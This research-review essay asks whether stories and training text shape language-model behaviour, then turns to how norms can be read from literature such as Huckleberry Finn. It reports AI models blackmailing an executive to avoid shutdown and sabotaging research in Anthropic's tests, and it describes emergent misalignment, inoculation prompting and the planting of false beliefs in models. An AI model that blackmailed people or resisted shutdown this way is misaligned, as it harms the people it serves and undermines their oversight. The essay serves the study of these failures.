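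This result matters for any claim that science fiction makes AI systems misbehave. If thousands of long stories about good machines barely changed a model's answers, long stories about evil machines may not change them much either. Essays, forum posts and research papers about dangerous AI describe the same conduct in far fewer words and might influence a model more.

### Blackmail at Summit Bridge

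The best-known example of a language model behaving like a fictional villain comes from a test published in 2025 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes the scenario. An AI that handles email at an invented company, Summit Bridge, reads that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, as did Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

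Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, give Anthropic's own account of the causes and of what the company did about them. They started with three hypotheses:

- The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally rewarded such conduct.
- Claude had generalised badly from some other part of its training, such as learning to complete difficult tasks.
- The safety training had left a gap, and in situations it didn't cover, Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

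Kutasov and colleagues now think the third is largely responsible. At the time, nearly all of Claude's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, in which it couldn't send emails or take other actions. They think Claude treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do.

They reject the first two hypotheses partly because models kept improving during further training with rewards. But that experiment used only exercises chosen to teach harmlessness, so it is weaker evidence against the second hypothesis. Training on other tasks might still have contributed.

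In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 had an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. It did so significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was named Claude. This fits the idea that a model's conduct depends on the character it is playing, since the safety training had been about a character called Claude. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the rate was still quite high when the AI was named Claude.

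The model evidently had access to the norm against blackmail. In one example, it wrote in its reasoning that using the affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail" and was an ethical grey area, but decided to do it anyway because its instructions were to serve American interests.

### Stories about admirable machines

If Claude had learned to expect bad conduct from AIs, stories about well-behaved AIs might change that expectation. Kutasov and colleagues had a pretrained model write fiction about superintelligent AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and act. They then trained another model on 14 million tokens of these stories, followed by ordinary chat examples. This model misbehaved significantly less in the tests than one trained on the chat examples without the stories.

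None of the stories was specifically about blackmail or designed to resemble the tests, which makes the result more impressive than a good score after practice on the same problem. But the comparison model wasn't trained on other text in place of the stories, so this experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the good conduct of the AIs in the stories and how much from extra training on fiction of any kind.

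A larger collection combined stories with documents about the constitution, written to look like blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. It reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The rate kept falling as the researchers added text, up to about 350 million tokens.

About 12,000 more stories dealt with what the researchers call good "mental health". Their characters set boundaries, handle criticism of themselves and stay calm in difficult conversations, and the narration describes their thoughts and feelings. Many are about an AI talking to a difficult user. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced misconduct further, by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological detail was necessary, and suggest that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

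This seems to conflict with the poor results from *Huckleberry Finn*. The most likely reason is that Anthropic's stories were about AIs and explained the AIs' decisions, while many of the rewritten classics gave the AI a supporting role. Anthropic also used larger models and a different test, so the two results are hard to compare.

According to the appendix, Anthropic's researchers told the model that wrote the documents to vary the tone, and allowed some documents to criticise the constitution. But they didn't want any examples of models breaking it, because a model trained on them might learn that "this is how they behave".

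### Good examples with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues also tried the more obvious remedy of showing Claude how to behave in situations like the tests. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by doing something unethical, and kept about 10,000 responses in which the AI didn't. Training on these examples had surprisingly little effect, reducing the average rate of misconduct from 22% to 15% across three tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

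The researchers then produced new responses that also discussed the ethics of the choice. In both sets, the AI did the right thing, but in the first it often simply got on with its work and ignored the opportunity to cheat. The results were:

| Training examples | Average misconduct afterwards |
|---|---|
| None of these | 22% |
| Refusals | 15% |
| Refusals with ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| A larger set of refusals with ethical reasoning | About 1% |

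These figures shouldn't be compared with the fall from 65% to 19%, which came from a different experiment and concerned only blackmail.

A set of ordinary conversations worked about as well as the text in the last row, though it was only one twenty-eighth as long. In each conversation, Claude advises a user who faces a dilemma. One user, who protects a power grid from hackers, asks whether software should be allowed to cut off more of the network without human approval. Claude faces no threat of shutdown there and has no opportunity to blackmail anyone. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution more closely, the misconduct rate was 19%, so the quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered a great deal.

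If an AI refuses to blackmail someone and gives no reason, it may have refused because blackmail is wrong, because it expected to be caught or because it was busy with something else. A model trained to predict the refusal could learn any of these reasons, and they lead to different conduct in other situations. A response that gives the reason narrows the possibilities, and fiction can do the same by narrating a character's thoughts. Nobody has shown that the training works this way inside the model, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand several of their results.

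### Did science fiction cause the blackmail?

Kutasov and colleagues found that stories about good AIs reduce misconduct, but they didn't test whether stories about evil AIs caused it. Stories about good AIs could reduce misconduct even if it had some other cause.

Anthropic's technical report says that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AIs from science fiction. *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version for the public, attributes the behavior to the pretrained model and doesn't mention science fiction. The company was more definite on social media. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, it wrote that it believed the "original source" was internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation.

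News coverage stated the claim even more firmly. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reported that Anthropic thought the misconduct was "primarily the result" of such text. The Next Web's headline says Claude learned to blackmail from stories, although the article calls this explanation plausible and possibly incomplete. The article also describes the remedy as stories about AIs in the same kind of trap as Claude, which merges two separate methods, one that used stories and another that used examples resembling the test.

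The blackmail has other plausible sources besides fiction about evil AI. The scenario puts a secret affair and a threatened shutdown in the same mailbox, and characters in fiction usually use a secret like that. A model could predict blackmail from stories about human blackmailers, even if it had never read about an evil machine. The effect of changing Claude's name doesn't identify the source, because a model that stops playing Claude might start playing a ruthless human employee. "Internet text" about evil AI includes news reports and safety research as well as novels.

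In this debate, hyperstition is the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps to bring it about. The essay *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* argues that the company has presented only "vaguely related" research as evidence for this idea. It accepts, however, that some current AI misconduct is probably role-play based on pretraining. It also quotes Anthropic's observation that assistants early in post-training sometimes express a desire to take over the world to make as many paperclips as possible.

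The paperclips come from a well-known thought experiment, told as a warning, about a machine that pursues a harmless-sounding goal with disastrous results. Models are unlikely to have got the idea anywhere else, so the paperclips are better evidence than the blackmail that models borrow from text about AI. But this evidence shows only that models sometimes repeat the villain's ambitions, not that they act on them.

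### Perfect scores

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. This doesn't show that good stories improved all of them, because Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those scenarios. It had apparently learned to behave well in that kind of test without learning to behave well more generally.

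The perfect scores of later models are more meaningful, because Anthropic didn't train them on those scenarios. But it changed several other parts of their training when it added stories and documents. If Anthropic pretrained a model after publishing the test, its training data could also include descriptions of the test, and the model might recognise Kyle. For its experiments, the company used models it had pretrained before publication, partly to rule this out.

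A direct test of the claim about science fiction would train two models on the same text, except that one model's text would leave out fiction about evil machines. Tice and colleagues' filter came close, but it removed nearly everything about AI, including fiction, research and news. Training a model of the size they used costs about $35,000, so a test with a narrower filter would be affordable. But a model that small could only answer questions about blackmail. Researchers would need a much larger and more expensive model to see whether it would blackmail Kyle.

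## Does marking conduct as wrong or fictional stop a model from learning it?

If models learn misconduct from what they read, one possible remedy is to label it, as a parent might interrupt Ilse's tale to say that stealing is wrong. To test whether labels work, researchers keep the content the same and change only the frame, the surrounding words that present the content as requested, harmful, false or invented. The best-known experiment of this kind used computer code instead of stories.

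In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer programming requests with code that had security flaws. The users in the examples hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. They praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Researchers call this spread from narrow training to broad misconduct "emergent misalignment".

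Betley and colleagues also trained models on two comparison sets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. Neither set produced the broad misconduct, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also reports. Since the flawed code was the same whether or not users gave a legitimate purpose, the requests must have made the difference. Betley and colleagues suggested that an assistant that writes flawed code for a teacher needn't be malicious, while one that secretly adds flaws to a user's program probably is.

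The teacher's request differs from a warning because it gives an innocent reason for writing insecure code and doesn't condemn it.

### Asking for the bad behaviour

Two groups of researchers turned this idea into a training method, inoculation prompting. They add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then remove the instruction when they use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, showed the effect with a harmless case. They trained a small model on answers to maths problems that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters, and changed only the instruction that came before them. Afterwards, they told the model just to be helpful and concise:

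| Instruction during training | Answers in English capitals | Answers in ordinary Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | 2% | 0% |
| Always respond in Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Always use capitals | 0% | 96% |

The model in the first row learned both habits, so it mostly answered in Spanish and in capital letters. The other two models mostly kept the habit that the instruction hadn't mentioned. The effect depended on the wording of the test, though. When the test didn't include the request to be concise, the model told to respond in Spanish answered in English capital letters only 35% of the time.

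Tan and colleagues then put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of the insecure code examples. Models trained this way misbehaved far less in ordinary conversation, although they still wrote insecure code. The same sentence worked for examples of cheating on tasks, and even for examples in which an assistant merely had unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. (Training on those tastes without the instruction had also caused some broad misconduct, for reasons that aren't clear.)

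An instruction has this effect only if it describes the behaviour. Telling the model that its code often had a subtle error worked, but a placebo of similar length that said only that users often asked for code did not.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on four other problems:

- code that passes the visible test but fails on other inputs
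- a false association between restaurant reviews that mention ambiance and high ratings
- agreement with a user's wrong answers in maths
- abusive replies on Reddit

In each case, suitable instructions reduced the bad habit without much loss of the skill the researchers wanted to teach. Unrelated instructions, such as a request to answer in English, worked poorly.

But small changes in wording could matter a great deal. Telling a model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" that way. In the Reddit experiment, asking for a very mean and disrespectful reply worked well, while asking for a reply that would trigger a moderation system didn't. The second request effectively labels the reply as rule-breaking without describing it. This was only one prompt, but it suggests that labeling conduct "unacceptable" may work less well than describing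 it.

### Why a request might protect a model

Tan and colleagues think that the instruction works by making the behaviour less surprising. Training changes a model most when it predicts a text badly. In a simple choice between two outcomes, the push towards the outcome in the training text is proportional to:

1 − the probability that the model already gave that outcome

Suppose a model assigns insecure code a probability of 2% after an ordinary request and 80% after a request for flawed examples. The push toward insecure code is then 0.98 in the first case and 0.20 in the second, about a fifth as strong. The model can also reduce its remaining error by learning to write flawed code when asked, without becoming more malicious in general. These percentages are invented, and real training involves many choices at once.

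Wichers and colleagues found some support for this explanation. The more strongly an instruction brought out the bad behaviour before training, the better it tended to protect the model afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four comparisons. In a fifth, the model hadn't yet learned to follow instructions, and no instruction brought out the behaviour beforehand. That measurement therefore couldn't predict which instructions would work, though some did.

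Tan and colleagues ran a cleverer test using invented characters. They first trained a model to answer in German when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on more German answers, all introduced by "You are Alice". The model still answered in Spanish when told "You are Bob". When they skipped the first stage, it answered in German as Bob too. Introducing the German answers with "You are Alice" kept the model from using German as Bob only if it already associated Alice with German.

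A reader does something similar by attributing the praise of Ilse's brother to gratitude instead of concluding that the town generally admires thieves.

### When the frame becomes a trigger

A model that learns to misbehave only inside a frame may misbehave again when a prompt resembles that frame. Dubiński and colleagues retrained GPT-4.1 on the insecure code for teachers. It gave almost no bad answers to the standard test questions, such as how to make money quickly. When they reworded the questions to look like requests from someone preparing a class, it gave bad answers 7.1% of the time, even though the new wording included a statement that the answer wouldn't intentionally contain errors. In one reply to a question about gender roles, it said that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code gave almost no bad answers to either version. GPT-4o, an older model trained on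 the same data, gave bad answers only 0.3% of the time, so the problem doesn't affect every model equally.

Inoculation prompts had similar side effects. After training with the "malicious, evil" instruction, GPT-4.1 also misbehaved when told to be direct and honest, which the original model didn't do. Training seems to have linked misconduct partly to any instruction about the model's character.

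Another experiment comes closer to a fictional frame. The training set included 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for a favourite composer. Models trained on it without a protective instruction called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same unusual format as the examples. Dubiński and colleagues then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of answers when tested without that instruction. The rate was close to 100% when the researchers included the instruction in tests of the models they kept for analysis. Some models also called themselves Hitler when told to be funny while roleplaying, or never to adopt unexpected characters.

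Marking the answers as roleplay therefore limited where the character appeared, but it didn't stop the models from learning the character. The children in Bandura's experiment likewise learned the acts they saw punished, and performed them once someone offered them stickers.

Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its models. In that kind of training, a model usually learns from answers it has written itself, which may be safer. To test this, they trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. When they later repeated the exact training instruction, the model misbehaved 11.6% of the time if it had written the wrong answers itself, and 21.6% if another model had. Including written reasoning in the training examples also helped in some tests, but neither measure eliminated the misbehavior.

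### Warnings that a claim is false

Unlike the earlier frames, which present the content as requested or give a reason for it, a warning rejects the content. Negation neglect occurs when a model trains on documents that label a claim false but learns to treat the claim as true anyway.

After reading a paper on the subject, a forum user, gabeorosan, tried several warnings. Putting "The document below is false" before the text did little to reduce the model's belief in it. Attributing the text to a known fiction author, or adding a credible expert who said it was false, seemed to reduce that belief significantly. The experiment directly tested whether marking a text as fiction works, but it used only one claim. Another user pointed out that the model might have just learned to disbelieve that claim, and gabeorosan agreed. The differences had come largely from phrasing, such as whether the warning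 mentioned athletics or medals, and general warnings were hard to get to work.

The evidence is much better on how firmly models hold claims once they have learned them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false claims in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta. For each claim, they trained a copy on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The resulting model used the wrong temperature even when nobody asked about it directly, for example when writing software for an oven.

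Slocum and colleagues then warned the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. The warning reduced the models' belief in the false claims only slightly. Arguing with the models over four turns also failed to correct most of these beliefs. Belief was weaker when a claim contradicted basic knowledge. For example, a model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could recognise it as false when asked to find the error in a text.

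In this experiment, the warning came after the model had trained on documents that contained no denials. The result therefore shows that a late correction often fails, but not how well an earlier one would have worked.

A denial can fail because it repeats the claim. A document might say once that a story about an athlete is false and then describe her medals for three pages, and a model trained on it has to predict all of those sentences. Models also have trouble with the word "not". Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that recent models gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37–71% of cases. For example, a model might answer "Madrid" both when asked what is the capital of Spain and when asked what is not.

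*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) traces some of these errors to a shortcut learned in pretraining. The models register the negation, but another internal process favours the usual answer and can override it. In two models that had only been pretrained, *Represented but misread* (2026) found an internal truth signal that depended on whether a city and a country matched but didn't change when the sentence included "not". Fine-tuning corrected the models' answers. These studies are about answering questions, so they only suggest why a model might ignore a denial during training.

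### Labels that work while a model is reading

Labels can work well when a model reads examples before answering but isn't trained on them. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, then asked it questions on other subjects. The rate of misaligned answers was higher when the advice appeared as examples of how an assistant answers than when it appeared as documents to consult, by 30.0 percentage points for the financial advice and 31.6 for the sports advice. With the documents, the rate stayed below 1%.

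Question-and-answer examples of the financial advice also had no effect when the researchers labelled them as bad examples or as somebody else's case. But when they kept the advice in documents and asked the model to continue in the same style, the rate rose from 0% to 68.0%. The advice evidently affected the model only when the model treated it as a pattern for its own conduct. Several other models showed no difference between the two presentations, so this result depends on the model.

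Together with negation neglect, these results suggest that a model can correctly use a label in its context but still fail to connect that label to what it learns in training. The comparison is inexact because Liu and colleagues tested advice, while negation neglect concerns factual claims.

### Marking bad text or removing it

Developers can also label the text used in pretraining, though there is far too much of it for people to annotate by hand. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak et al., 2023) proposes a method in which a program scores each sentence or line, for example for offensive language, and puts a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. When developers use the model, they begin each prompt with the "good" marker.

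The advantage is easy to see with invented numbers. Suppose that 10% of the training text is bad, and that characters take revenge in 50% of the bad passages and 1% of the good ones. The overall rate is:

(0.1 × 50%) + (0.9 × 1%) = 5.9%

A model trained without markers should write revenge scenes at about that rate. A model trained with markers should do so 1% of the time when it starts from the "good" marker, and so should a model trained only on the good passages. The model trained with markers has also learned what the bad passages are like. Tan and colleagues cite this method as evidence that descriptions added during pretraining can improve a model's behaviour. The method seems to work less smoothly when developers add the markers late. When Korbak and colleagues introduced them to a model that had already trained without them, its behaviour and ability both got notably worse during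 the first 100 million tokens.

In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini and colleagues inserted a warning tag at random places in passages that a program had judged unsafe, and never in safe passages. The tags equaled 5% of each unsafe passage's length. The model therefore learned to predict the tag near unsafe text. When it writes, a search procedure can avoid continuations that make the tag likely. A model that had never read unsafe text couldn't provide this warning.

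Like the penalty that Peng and colleagues used on GPT-2, both methods respond to what a text depicts, whether or not the text endorses it. To mark stance, developers would need a program that can judge endorsement more reliably than the lawyers at the *Madame Bovary* trial did.

Removing the text altogether has the same difficulty and loses more information. If a filter took out every story about theft, the training data would contain few thieves, but also few courts, apologies or angry victims. A model might learn that people rarely steal without learning that they disapprove of stealing. It would probably also be worse at recognising a fraud when a user needed help dealing with one.

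Bad examples can also teach useful skills. Wichers and colleagues trained a model entirely on code written to cheat on a test. With two of the four inoculation prompts they used, the model wrote more correct solutions than it had before training. It had apparently learned to follow instructions and write valid code from examples that a filter would have deleted. Filtering has a clear advantage when the content itself is dangerous, because a model trained on marked examples still learns the content, and someone may find a way to make the model produce it.

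The filter that Tice and colleagues applied to text about AI, described in the previous section, reduced bad choices, but adding examples of good conduct reduced them much more. None of these studies compared marking, removing and adding examples on the same collection of stories.

### Why some frames work and others fail

Researchers judged the successful and unsuccessful frames partly by different standards. Tan and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code presented as being for teaching still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained without that frame. The frame had only stopped malice from spreading to other subjects. Tests of planted claims measure whether a model learned the claims themselves, and by that standard the teaching frame would also look like a failure.

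Distance from the training examples also matters. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that models showed more misconduct on test questions that were closer to the harmful training data in the model's internal representation, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and misconduct. A question about an athlete's medals is very close to a false article about that athlete, while a question about making money is far from a programming exercise.

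Frames also differ in how much of the content they help a model predict. With "You always speak in Spanish", a model can predict almost exactly what to expect, whereas "The document below is false" leaves most of the document unpredictable because it doesn't specify the false claim. If the explanation by Tan and colleagues is right, a specific frame should do more than a general denial to stop a model from learning the content.

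An experiment with false claims fits this idea. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to make a model believe whatever a tag contained. They trained it on documents about thousands of false claims, stating the relevant claim in a tag before each document. With 10,000 training claims, the model acted on 86% of new claims on simple questions without mentioning the tag, up from 9% before training. But it remained much better at telling real things from invented ones than models trained on documents without the tag.

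The tag may have helped by making each false document predictable, so the model didn't have to change its general beliefs about the world. But Sutradhar and Roger also trained the model on true claims and on ordinary answers with no claim in the tag, and this extra material could explain some or all of the benefit. A direct test would compare a specific statement of the false claim with a general warning of the same length, with the same extra material for both.

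### From code and facts to stories

None of these experiments compared training on stories with a condemning narrator to training on the same stories with an approving one, so any conclusion about fiction is an inference. The results on code may overstate the danger of training on a novel, because the code examples teach the model to write the assistant's own replies, while a novel describes what somebody else did. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that this difference can matter. Third-person text isn't necessarily harmless, though, because the documents about badly behaved AIs in the previous section also described other characters and still influenced some models when used late in training.

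A story's disapproval often comes too late to work like an inoculation prompt. A model predicts a theft in the first chapter from the words before it, so the thief's imprisonment in the last chapter can't make the theft any less surprising. A sentence at the start that introduces the character as a habitual thief could. So opening a story with "Ilse had always been a thief" might do more to keep a model from drawing broad conclusions about sisters than ending it with "Stealing is wrong", even though the opening doesn't condemn stealing.

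A label at the start, such as "This is a work of fiction", avoids the problem of timing but is very general. It indicates that the story is invented, but not that it will include theft. The label would probably work best with details about the character and the plot, like those in a novel's blurb.

Even if a label works, the model could still misbehave in situations that resemble fiction. Dubiński and colleagues found a similar effect without using labels. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no bad answers to their ordinary test questions, but 8.7% of its answers were bad when they changed "bored on a road trip" to "bored on a fishing trip". Similarly, a model that had learned to expect blackmail only in thrillers might handle thousands of routine emails well, then misbehave when a real executive with a secret decides to switch it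 off.

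## Once a story's endorsement is known, whose norm is it?

A learner can read a story's stance correctly and still be wrong about the norms of the society it depicts, because the story may condemn what that society approves of. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884), a boy breaks one of his society's strictest rules and thinks he is wicked for it, but the novel presents him as right.

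### Huck and the slave hunters

The novel takes place in the 1830s or 1840s, when slavery was legal in Missouri. Huck, a white boy of 13 or 14, is running away from his violent father. Jim, a black man, is running away from Miss Watson, who owns him and plans to sell him. They drift down the Mississippi on a raft towards Cairo, Illinois, where slavery is illegal. As they get close, Jim talks excitedly about freedom. He says he will buy his wife and children, or have someone steal the children if their owner won't sell.

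Huck is horrified. He asks himself what Miss Watson did to him that he would let her property escape, and he feels sorry for the stranger who would lose Jim's children. He decides to paddle ashore and report Jim, and immediately feels "light as a feather". But as he leaves, Jim calls Huck his only friend. When two slave hunters ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, Huck says he is white. He goes back to the raft sure that he has done wrong.

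In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, Bennett (1974) pointed out that all of Huck's reasons favor turning Jim in. Huck never argues to himself that slavery is wrong or that nobody can own a person. He just feels sick and can't get the words out. Bennett described this as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, which sympathy wins. *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975), an early reply, took him to mean that sympathy's win was also a victory of irrationality over reason.

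A program that searched this chapter for explicit reasoning about right and wrong would find plenty, all of it supporting slavery. The novel conveys its own stance through irony, by having Huck worry about a slave owner he has never met and not about the children the man owns. Humanist Perspectives' *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* notes that Twain often commented on the episode at public readings. In his notes for an 1895 lecture, he described it as a collision between a sound heart and a deformed conscience.

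If a learner has to give a single answer about whether people may help a runaway slave, it will be wrong about somebody. It can be right about everyone if it records who holds each norm:

| Who | Attitude to helping a runaway slave | Evidence in the novel |
|---|---|---|
| Most white people in Huck's town | They condemn it | Huck expects them to despise him as an abolitionist |
| Abolitionists | They approve of it | Jim hopes one will steal his children for him |
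| Huck | He condemns it and does it anyway | He feels wicked after lying |
| The implied author | Approves of it | The irony about Huck's conscience |

The second row is easy to miss. *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* (Clarke, 2020) disputes Bennett's claim that slave-owning was not under critical pressure in rural Missouri. Abolitionists often crossed the river from Illinois with pamphlets, and Huck has heard of them. Even people who accepted slavery disagreed about how to treat slaves. Many white Missourians objected to selling them to the harsher plantations downriver, and Huck strongly disapproves of sales that separate families. "The society's norm" is therefore already a simplification.

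### What Huck does later

Near the end of the novel, Jim's captors lock him in a cabin that would be easy to open. Huck's friend Tom Sawyer knows that Miss Watson has already freed Jim in her will, but he insists on making the rescue as elaborate as the escapes in his favourite novels. Huck shows no concern when the boys fill the cabin with rats, snakes and spiders over three weeks, or when Jim damages his teeth on a piece of candlestick they have hidden in his food.

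If a learner concluded from the slave hunters episode that Huck is a good example, it would now learn that tormenting a prisoner is fun. It needs to judge each of Huck's actions separately, as it would Tony Soprano's.

Clarke uses these chapters to argue that sympathy is a poor protection against bad morality, because a person's morality shapes whom he sympathises with. Huck feels for the slave owner but never for Jim's wife and children, and he never decides that slavery is wrong. When Jim gives up a chance of freedom to stay with Tom, who has been shot, Huck concludes that Jim is "white inside", which makes an exception for Jim but leaves the rule unchanged. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly gives Huck more credit. In Clarke's summary of her view, Huck protects Jim because he has come to see him as a person without realising it.

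Clarke's evidence makes it hard to believe that Huck's view of black people changed much. But the novel may condemn more than Huck does. Clarke follows literary scholars who read the final chapters as an allegory of American race relations in the twenty years after the Civil War. On that reading, a story set under slavery is also about the treatment of people who were legally free, as Jim already is while he is held in the cabin. A learner that assigned the novel's norms only to the period in which it is set would miss this.

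### Do stories reflect their culture?

Riedl suggested that the protagonists of a culture's fiction act out its values. Huck fits this poorly, since he helps Jim against the values of his culture. The claim is more plausible for stories that people tell aloud in small communities, where the teller and the listeners live similar lives.

Smith, Schlaepfer and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperation and the evolution of hunter-gatherer storytelling*, studied such stories among the Agta, who live mainly by fishing, hunting and gathering in the Philippines. Three elders told the researchers four stories they normally tell children and one another. In one, the male sun fights the female moon over which of them should light the sky. They turn out to be equally strong and agree to divide the work into day and night. The researchers interpreted this as a lesson about equality and cooperation between the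 sexes. They also sorted 89 stories from seven foraging societies by subject and judged about 70% to be about social behaviour.

Smith and colleagues then looked for a connection between storytelling and sharing. They asked 297 people in 18 camps to name their camp's best storytellers. They also had 290 adults play a game in private. Each player got up to ten tokens, each worth 125 grams of rice, about enough for a meal, and could keep each token or give it to a particular person in the camp. On average, players kept 62.6% of their rice.

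People gave more away in camps with more admired storytellers. Players gave away 2.2 percentage points more of their rice (plausible range 0.5 to 3.8) for each additional percentage point in the average share of the camp that named each person as a good storyteller. Skilled storytellers also had about twice the odds of being chosen as someone to live with, and 0.53 more living children on average.

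These results fit the idea that stories spread cooperative norms, but they are correlations, as the researchers acknowledge. Friendly camps might share more rice and also enjoy more stories. The researchers counted nominations rather than stories, so the game doesn't show what anyone in a particular camp had heard. The evidence about the content of Agta norms comes from four tales and the researchers' interpretation of them.

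That interpretation is believable because it agrees with other evidence, such as the Agta's extensive food sharing. A norm learner could check its conclusions in the same way. But one such match, in a society that anthropologists already knew well, doesn't show how often stories would mislead someone who had no other evidence.

### Admired rule-breakers

In another Agta story, a giant threatens to eat a monkey and his friends. The monkey lures the giant into a cave full of bee and ant nests, and the giant dies. The other animals congratulate the monkey but remind him that an eagle could still catch him. Smith and colleagues see the reminder as a way of stopping a leader from getting too powerful.

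The monkey resembles the heroes of trickster tales, who win by lying, stealing or cheating. Examples include Anansi the spider, from West Africa and the Caribbean, and Br'er Rabbit, from the African American tradition. Audiences plainly enjoy these characters. A learner could correctly infer that a tale endorses the trick, then wrongly infer that its tellers approve of dishonesty in general. Br'er Rabbit mostly deceives stronger animals who want to eat him, and a society could admire that while still expecting people to be honest with their neighbours.

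Some trickster tales are even weaker evidence of their audience's norms. Anansi's greed often leads him to cheat his friends and end up looking foolish. Part of the pleasure may be in watching someone break rules that the audience intends to keep.

It can also be hard to say whose norm a trickster tale expresses. Enslaved people in the American South told stories about Br'er Rabbit, a weak animal who outwits stronger ones, and the meaning may have been obvious to them. The white journalist Joel Chandler Harris published his own versions from about 1880, adding an elderly former slave who tells them to a white boy. A learner that recorded Harris's versions simply as American stories of 1880 would leave out the enslaved people who first told the tales.

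### Who wrote the story, and when?

In 1847 Missouri banned schools from teaching black people to read or write. A collection of Missouri fiction from that time would therefore contain very little by the people with the most reason to approve of Jim's escape. Even perfect stance detection would not recover their norms from it. Oral stories have a milder version of this problem. Of the 125 Agta whom Smith and colleagues classified as skilled storytellers, 74 were women, and older people were more likely to qualify.

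Protest literature is good evidence about its author and often about the author's opponents. Harriet Beecher Stowe's *Uncle Tom's Cabin* (1852) condemns slavery, but Stowe would have had little reason to write it if everyone had agreed with her. Other writers replied with novels defending slavery, such as Mary Eastman's *Aunt Phillis's Cabin*, published the same year. A learner that averaged the two books would conclude that Americans were undecided, when in fact many held firm and opposing views.

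Satire can be evidence of two norms at once. Swift's *A Modest Proposal* works only on readers who already condemn eating babies, so it is strong evidence that his readers held that norm. It also suggests that Swift thought too few of them condemned how the rich treated the poor.

Stories stay in print after people stop sharing their norms. The Roman poet Horace wrote that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. Bennett quotes a First World War poem in which Wilfred Owen describes a soldier choking on gas and calls Horace's line "the old Lie". A program that found the line in both poems would need to detect that one endorses it and the other condemns it, and that the poems are more than 1,900 years apart. Recording a norm's date also keeps information that deleting the norm would lose, as happened when researchers removed the racist plots from *Plotto*.

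To learn from literature, a program like Olson and Forbus's would also need to record who held each norm and when.

### From "is" to "ought"

Even if a learner correctly records that most white Missourians in the 1840s condemned helping runaway slaves, it doesn't follow that Huck should have turned Jim in. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step.

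Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) use a modern version of this point in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*. An argument can't establish a normative conclusion, meaning one about what is right or what anyone should do, unless at least one of its premises is normative. For example, the fact that few people tell the truth doesn't make lying ethical.

This gap doesn't prevent anyone from learning a society's norms from its stories. "Most white Missourians condemned helping runaways" describes a moral attitude, but it is a claim about people, and its truth doesn't depend on what Huck ought to do. Kim and colleagues likewise classify "Many people find deception to be unethical" as a descriptive statement. Inferring a story's stance from its signs, and a society's norm from that stance, involves a lot of uncertainty, but both inferences are about what people think.

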